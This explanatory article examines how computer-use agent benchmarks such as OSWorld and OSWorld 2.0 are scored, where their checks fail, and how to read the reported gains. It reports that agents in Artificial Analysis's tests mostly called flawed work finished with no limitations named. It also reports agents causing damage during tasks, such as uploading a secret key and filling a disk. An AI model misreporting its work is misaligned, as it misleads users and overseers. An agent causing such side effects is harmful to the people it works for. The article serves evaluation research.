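Coding benchmarks can reuse tests written by a project's programmers, but tasks like tidying a spreadsheet or booking a hotel don't come with tests. Developers of computer-use benchmarks therefore have to write a script for each task that checks the machine after the agent stops to see whether the task is done. On OSWorld, the benchmark cited in most announcements, the top score rose from 12% to 90% in less than two and a half years. How to interpret that rise depends on how well the scripts work and how hard the tasks are.

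### One OSWorld task from start to finish

In one of the simplest OSWorld tasks, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big to click and wants to zoom out a little. A setup script prepares the virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet at 260% zoom. The harness then sends the agent the instruction and a screenshot.

The agent replies with a line of Python code that controls the mouse or keyboard, such as a click at particular coordinates on the zoom bar. The harness carries out the click and sends a new screenshot. If the cells look a sensible size, the agent declares the task finished. A checking script then reads the zoom level and passes the agent if the level is lower than before.

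The script checks only the final state, so an agent would get the same credit for using a menu or a keyboard shortcut. This is the method's main appeal, because most computer tasks can be done in several ways.

### Checks that accept too much or too little

Epoch AI read all 361 tasks in the usual version of OSWorld and found that a script that checks whether an agent has zoomed out accepts any reduction, so the agent could shrink the sheet to an unusable 10% and still pass.

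Other scripts are too strict. In one task, the user wants to see hire cars available in Boston from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires a time of noon on both days, which the user never mentioned. In another, the stored answer to a price calculation is 24.93, while Epoch AI's own calculation gives 25.27.

Some scripts reject valid solutions that their makers didn't think of. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. A careful person might change the spacing of the empty line between them or leave it alone, and the lab decided that a script should accept both.

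About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent passes them by saying so. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, not far below the best agent's 12.2% when the benchmark came out in April 2024. A few of these tasks turned out to be possible. XLANG Lab had marked changing the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible, until agents did it by installing an extension.

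The setup can fail too. In one task, the agent must insert a picture at the cursor, which the setup script positions by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the key presses can fail to move the cursor as intended, and the agent starts from the wrong state.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five web, business and desktop benchmarks had graded as failures, and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

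If graders reject acceptable work in 10.7% of failed runs, correcting those errors would add 1.6 points to a score of 85% and 8.6 points to a score of 20%. The rate is probably higher for the stronger agent, because genuine failures become rarer as agents improve and unfair rejections make up more of the failures that remain. The audit covers only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often graders accept bad work. As with coding tests, the two kinds of error together can shrink the gap between a weak agent and a strong one.

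### From 12% to 90%

The best results reported on OSWorld at various dates, with the human figure for comparison:

| Date | Who or what | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent at release | 12.2% |
| April 2024 | Human testers | 72.4% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1, on the repaired tasks | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Simular's Agent S | 72.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Shizai Agent | 90.2% |

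The first two figures are from Xie and colleagues. The last is from the Hangzhou journalist 沈 (2026), whose article *杭州AI团队登顶全球权威测试榜单* reported that a local company's agent was the first to pass 90%. That agent's score is the highest published, but not every list includes it. At the end of September, Steel.dev, which tracks published results, still ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first, with 86.1%.

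Scores this high leave little room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors. An agent that passed every sound task and failed every faulty one would therefore score about 90%, a level Shizai Agent has already reached. But it may have passed some faulty tasks, which the zoom example shows is possible, and XLANG Lab may have repaired others since Epoch AI's review.

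News reports often treat the human score as a milestone. Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that Agent S was the first system to beat the human baseline, scoring 72.6% against 72.36%. That difference of 0.24 percentage points amounts to less than one of the 361 tasks.

The comparison also isn't quite fair to the humans, because they attempted the original tasks in 2024, before XLANG Lab repaired the scripts that rejected good work. They might well have scored higher with the repaired scripts, in which case agents would have overtaken them later than December 2025.

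The testers were college students, and many of them probably didn't know the software. Their median time per task was about two minutes, but some tasks took them 15 minutes, and Epoch AI suspects that they spent much of the extra time learning programs such as the image editor GIMP. They probably failed tasks for several reasons, including unclear instructions, broken tasks and a lack of motivation.

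The 72.4% is therefore the success rate of students on short tasks in partly unfamiliar programs. An office worker uses the same few programs every day and knows what the manager means by a vague request. More importantly, the worker has to decide which short tasks need doing and fit them together, and OSWorld doesn't test either skill.

### Short jobs that often don't need the mouse

Most OSWorld tasks would take a person only a few minutes. Abhyankar and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, counted the fewest actions (clicks, key presses and text entries) that each task requires. The median is six, and a typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green. Only 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of these, marking a set of multiple-choice exams, takes 104.

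About a third of the tasks involve more than one program, such as downloading a file in the browser and then editing it elsewhere. All the tasks run on Linux, mostly with free software such as LibreOffice. Epoch AI doubts that the use of Linux matters much, because developers probably train their models on Windows as well.

Many tasks hardly test whether an agent can use a graphical interface. About 15% need only a terminal, and for another 30%, an agent can avoid much of the clicking by writing a script. In one task, the agent has to fill each blank cell in a table with the value from the cell above, which it can do with a few lines of Python instead of the spreadsheet program. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages to build a table of contacts, even though its harness had no tool for running code.

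If a user only wants a spreadsheet filled in, it doesn't matter whether the agent writes a script or clicks through the interface. But when agents can use scripts, a higher score may come from better programming, which won't help with an old booking system that has no files to edit and no commands to type.

In many other tasks, the hardest part is working out what the user wants. One instruction is to align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box is part of a group. One of the two Epoch AI reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. The reviewers noticed that people who knew slide or image conventions well found fewer tasks unclear. So part of the score measures knowledge of these conventions, which is useful at work but is different from skill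 with a computer.

These percentages depend on judgement. One reviewer sorted every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The 10% figure for serious errors is probably the most reliable, since it includes mistakes that anyone can check.

OSWorld's score also doesn't account for time. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the shortest route for each task in OSWorld-Human, a version of the benchmark with records of how people do the tasks. The median shortest route is six steps, while agents take about 30 steps per task on average. A few very long tasks raise the average shortest route above six, but agents still seem to take far more steps than they need. At each step the model has to process a new screenshot and choose an action, so an agent can take much longer than two minutes on a two-minute task and still get full marks.

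### Scores from different dates

OSWorld scores from early 2025 and 2026 come from different versions of the test. In July 2025, XLANG Lab announced OSWorld-Verified after about ten people had spent two months working on about 300 reported problems. The lab says it mostly changed the checking scripts and kept the tasks unchanged where possible, but Epoch AI found that most of the instructions had changed too.

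Many of the repairs make tasks easier to pass. The new scripts allow small differences in colour, ignore a missing dollar sign and accept several correct answers instead of one. The script that compares text documents used to give only zero or one, and now gives partial marks. An agent that hadn't improved could therefore have gained points in July 2025.

Another 10% of the instructions changed between July and Epoch AI's review. XLANG Lab kept the benchmark's name and location when it made these repairs, and many people still call it just "OSWorld", so it can be hard to tell which version a score comes from.

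Tasks can also break when websites change, and about 10% of them depend on live data from websites. The script for a hotel search on TripAdvisor looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG Lab found car hire sites that had begun to block automated visitors, and a speed-testing site that had removed the export button its task relied on. If a third of the live tasks stopped working, every agent would lose about 3 points.

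The number of tasks varies too, since evaluators may skip the eight that need Google Drive. An agent that scores 85% on the other 361 would score 83.2% on the full set of 369 if it failed all eight. The version of Xie and colleagues' benchmark in the UK government's testing software leaves out all tasks that need the internet unless the evaluator turns them on. It also offers a set of 39 tasks, on which a score of 85% would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 11 points.

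Most of the rise from 12% to 90% must be real, but a difference of a few points between two scores from different years could come entirely from the test.

### One model with scores from 9% to 56%

When XLANG Lab reran agents on the repaired tasks, OpenAI's model o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it could take. The same model scored 53.1% in a system called GTA1 and 56.0% in Agent S2.5. These systems add planning software and can use a separate model to find where to click.

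This is a much larger effect than most harness changes have on coding benchmarks, probably because o3 had no special training in using a computer. It could often decide what to do but not where to click. Claude Sonnet 4, which was better prepared for this work, scored 43.9% without such a system. As developers train more of these skills into the models, the extra software should matter less.

Agents with a tool for running code also scored considerably higher on the leaderboard than those with only the mouse and keyboard, according to Epoch AI. This is consistent with the large share of tasks that a script can solve. Repeated attempts can raise scores too, as they do on coding benchmarks.

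XLANG Lab tries to make results comparable by running agents on its own machines and listing those scores separately. Developers have to arrange this with the lab and let it publish how their agent works, and many report their own figures instead. According to Steel.dev, the runs behind self-reported scores can differ in step limits, system images and the tools an agent may use.

### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

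In June 2026 the lab released *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a much harder benchmark of 108 tasks. They take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as tasks in the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

One task is to submit a travel expense claim. The agent must read the company's guide, find the receipts in an email account and the charges in a bank account, and get the employee's details from an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence conflicts, and the agent should ask the user about it before submitting. A second model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

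The lab built its own copies of 31 websites, including the bank and the email service, so the tasks won't break when a live site is redesigned or blocks visitors. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible. The lab also looked for ways an agent could get credit without doing the task. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route and the script checked only the stops, an agent could pass with a driving route.

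The tasks may still not be typical of professional work. About 90% came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned about each field from tutorials, documentation and online discussions. Interviews with people who do the work produced good tasks but were too expensive to use often.

Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. It completed 20.6% of the tasks on the new benchmark, which was the best result at release. With only 108 tasks, the 95% interval is about 8 points each way, far smaller than the 63-point drop.

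Task length explains part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

Step limits matter even more than on the original benchmark, because a step doesn't mean the same thing for every agent. GPT-5.5 can perform several actions in one step, while Opus 4.7 performed one at a time in the runs below. The partial scores are from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) and the completion rates from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*:

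| Step limit | GPT-5.5, partial score | GPT-5.5, completed | Opus 4.7, partial score | Opus 4.7, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 46.7% | 13.0% | 20.3% | 4.6% |
| 300 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 39.8% | 13.0% |
| 500 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 49.1% | 13.9% |

GPT-5.5 looks more than twice as good as Opus 4.7 with a 150-step limit, but the two are about equal with a 500-step limit. The longer limit seems fairer because the shorter one mostly penalizes Opus 4.7 for working one action at a time, although a company that pays for each step might care about that.

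The work is also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt in its best run and GPT-5.5 about $26, or roughly $350 and $200 per completed task.

### Full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints. The strict completion rate, which Epoch AI calls binary accuracy, counts a task as completed only if every checkpoint passes. The benchmark also has a partial score because an agent can get most of a task right without completing it.

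Suppose the expenses claim has 27 checkpoints of equal weight. An agent fills in the form and attaches the receipts but misses the late email, so it fails three checkpoints. It earns 24/27, or 89%, in partial credit, but the task doesn't count as completed. If the agent passes 27, 24, 20 and 5 checkpoints on four such tasks, its average partial credit is 70% and its completion rate is 25%.

A finance department would probably send back the claim with the missing change, so the completion rate is a better measure of how useful an unsupervised agent is. The partial score is better for tracking progress. It also has some practical meaning if a person will finish the job, although that person first has to find the three mistakes among 27 details.

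With both scores, a reader can work out how much of the unfinished tasks an agent got right:

average credit on unfinished tasks = (partial score − completion rate) / (1 − completion rate)

Steel.dev lists both scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and for Simular's agent Sai. Together with the figures from XLANG Lab and Snorkel AI, this gives:

| Agent | Partial score | Completed | Credit on unfinished tasks |
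|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, best run | 77.7% | 44.3% | 60% |

Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's scores itself, with modified tasks and grading, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, also measured Sai's scores itself.

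Partial scores are easy to mistake for completion rates. Sai completed just over a quarter of the tasks, but Cross reported its 73% partial score as a success rate and concluded that an agent could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention. The article also ranked Sai ahead of Opus 5. Sai did have the higher partial score, 73% to 70.57%, but Opus 5 completed more tasks in both of the maximum-effort runs that Snorkel AI lists.

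Those two runs had completion rates of 44.33% and 31.43% for the same model at the same effort, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. No whole number of completed tasks out of 108 gives either rate. The first matches 43 out of 97 and the second 33 out of 105, so the runs may have left out different tasks, perhaps because some attempts crashed. Counting all the missing tasks as failures would lower the rates to 39.8% and 30.6%, which leaves most of the difference. A different version of the tasks or the grader could explain the rest.

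The best completion rate has therefore roughly doubled since June, or risen by about half if the lower run is more representative. The newest results are harder to compare with earlier ones. In November, Anthropic reported only a partial score for Claude Fable 5.2, 89.3% on the offline part of version 2.1. If Fable 5.2 earned 62% of the credit on unfinished tasks, as Fable 5.1 did on the earlier version, it completed about 72% of all the offline tasks. If it earned 80%, it completed only about 47%. Both are plausible, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised.

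### Where strong agents still lose points

Clicking and typing are no longer much of an obstacle. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, where agents saw only screenshots and couldn't open the files directly. Three models scored 98%, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis had meant to publish a benchmark, but couldn't find a fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models on browser use.

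The remaining errors came mostly from misreading the screen, and the agents rarely noticed. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that described the work as done and named no limitations. Running a task again often didn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on details that the model got wrong every time.

Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks with code tools and no browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and an attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. Companies therefore have a good reason to let agents use code wherever the software allows it. A score from screenshots alone can also understate what an agent with code tools will do.

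Agents that score 98% on these short jobs can still fail at long ones, because they fail at those for other reasons. On OSWorld 2.0, agents forgot conditions from the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result. Less than 7% of their activity went to finding and fixing their own mistakes.

Both scores can also miss damage an agent causes while working on a task. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a project's code as requested, but the code included a secret key. In another, an agent saw that the disk had 398 MB free and still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which ended up filling the disk. XLANG Lab checks for such side effects on some tasks but reports them separately, so a task can be scored as complete even if the agent left its user with a serious problem.

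### Judging the process or asking people

A grader can also look at how an agent worked. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and has language models judge whether an agent achieved each one. The project collected 67,000 human annotations to keep the judges close to human opinion. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test and 83.4% on OSWorld.

The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that OSWorld was too generous. An agent that fills a spreadsheet with a script may skip steps that the subgoals describe, and a judge might mark it down even though the result is good. Grading by subgoal is more useful for finding out where an agent goes wrong. An agent that clicks in the wrong place needs a different fix from one that wastes time on irrelevant actions, and a check of the final state doesn't show which problem occurred.

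Human judges can recognize a valid solution that no script anticipated, and they can notice when an agent has ignored part of a request. This is especially useful on live websites, where the right answer may change from day to day. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), people re-scored the work of web agents on live sites, and the results suggested that earlier reports had been too optimistic. Qian's audit suggests that scores were too low, but the two findings are compatible. Qian looked only for good work that graders had failed, and judges who review every run can also find bad work that was passed.

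XLANG Lab's leaderboard also links to Computer Agent Arena, where users choose between agents. Users care about things that a scoring script doesn't measure, such as how long they had to wait. But a choice between two agents gives only a ranking, and one wins even if both did the job badly. Users may also be easy to mislead, given how often agents in Artificial Analysis' tests reported flawed work as finished. A user who doesn't check the numbers in a spreadsheet could easily prefer the agent with the more confident summary.
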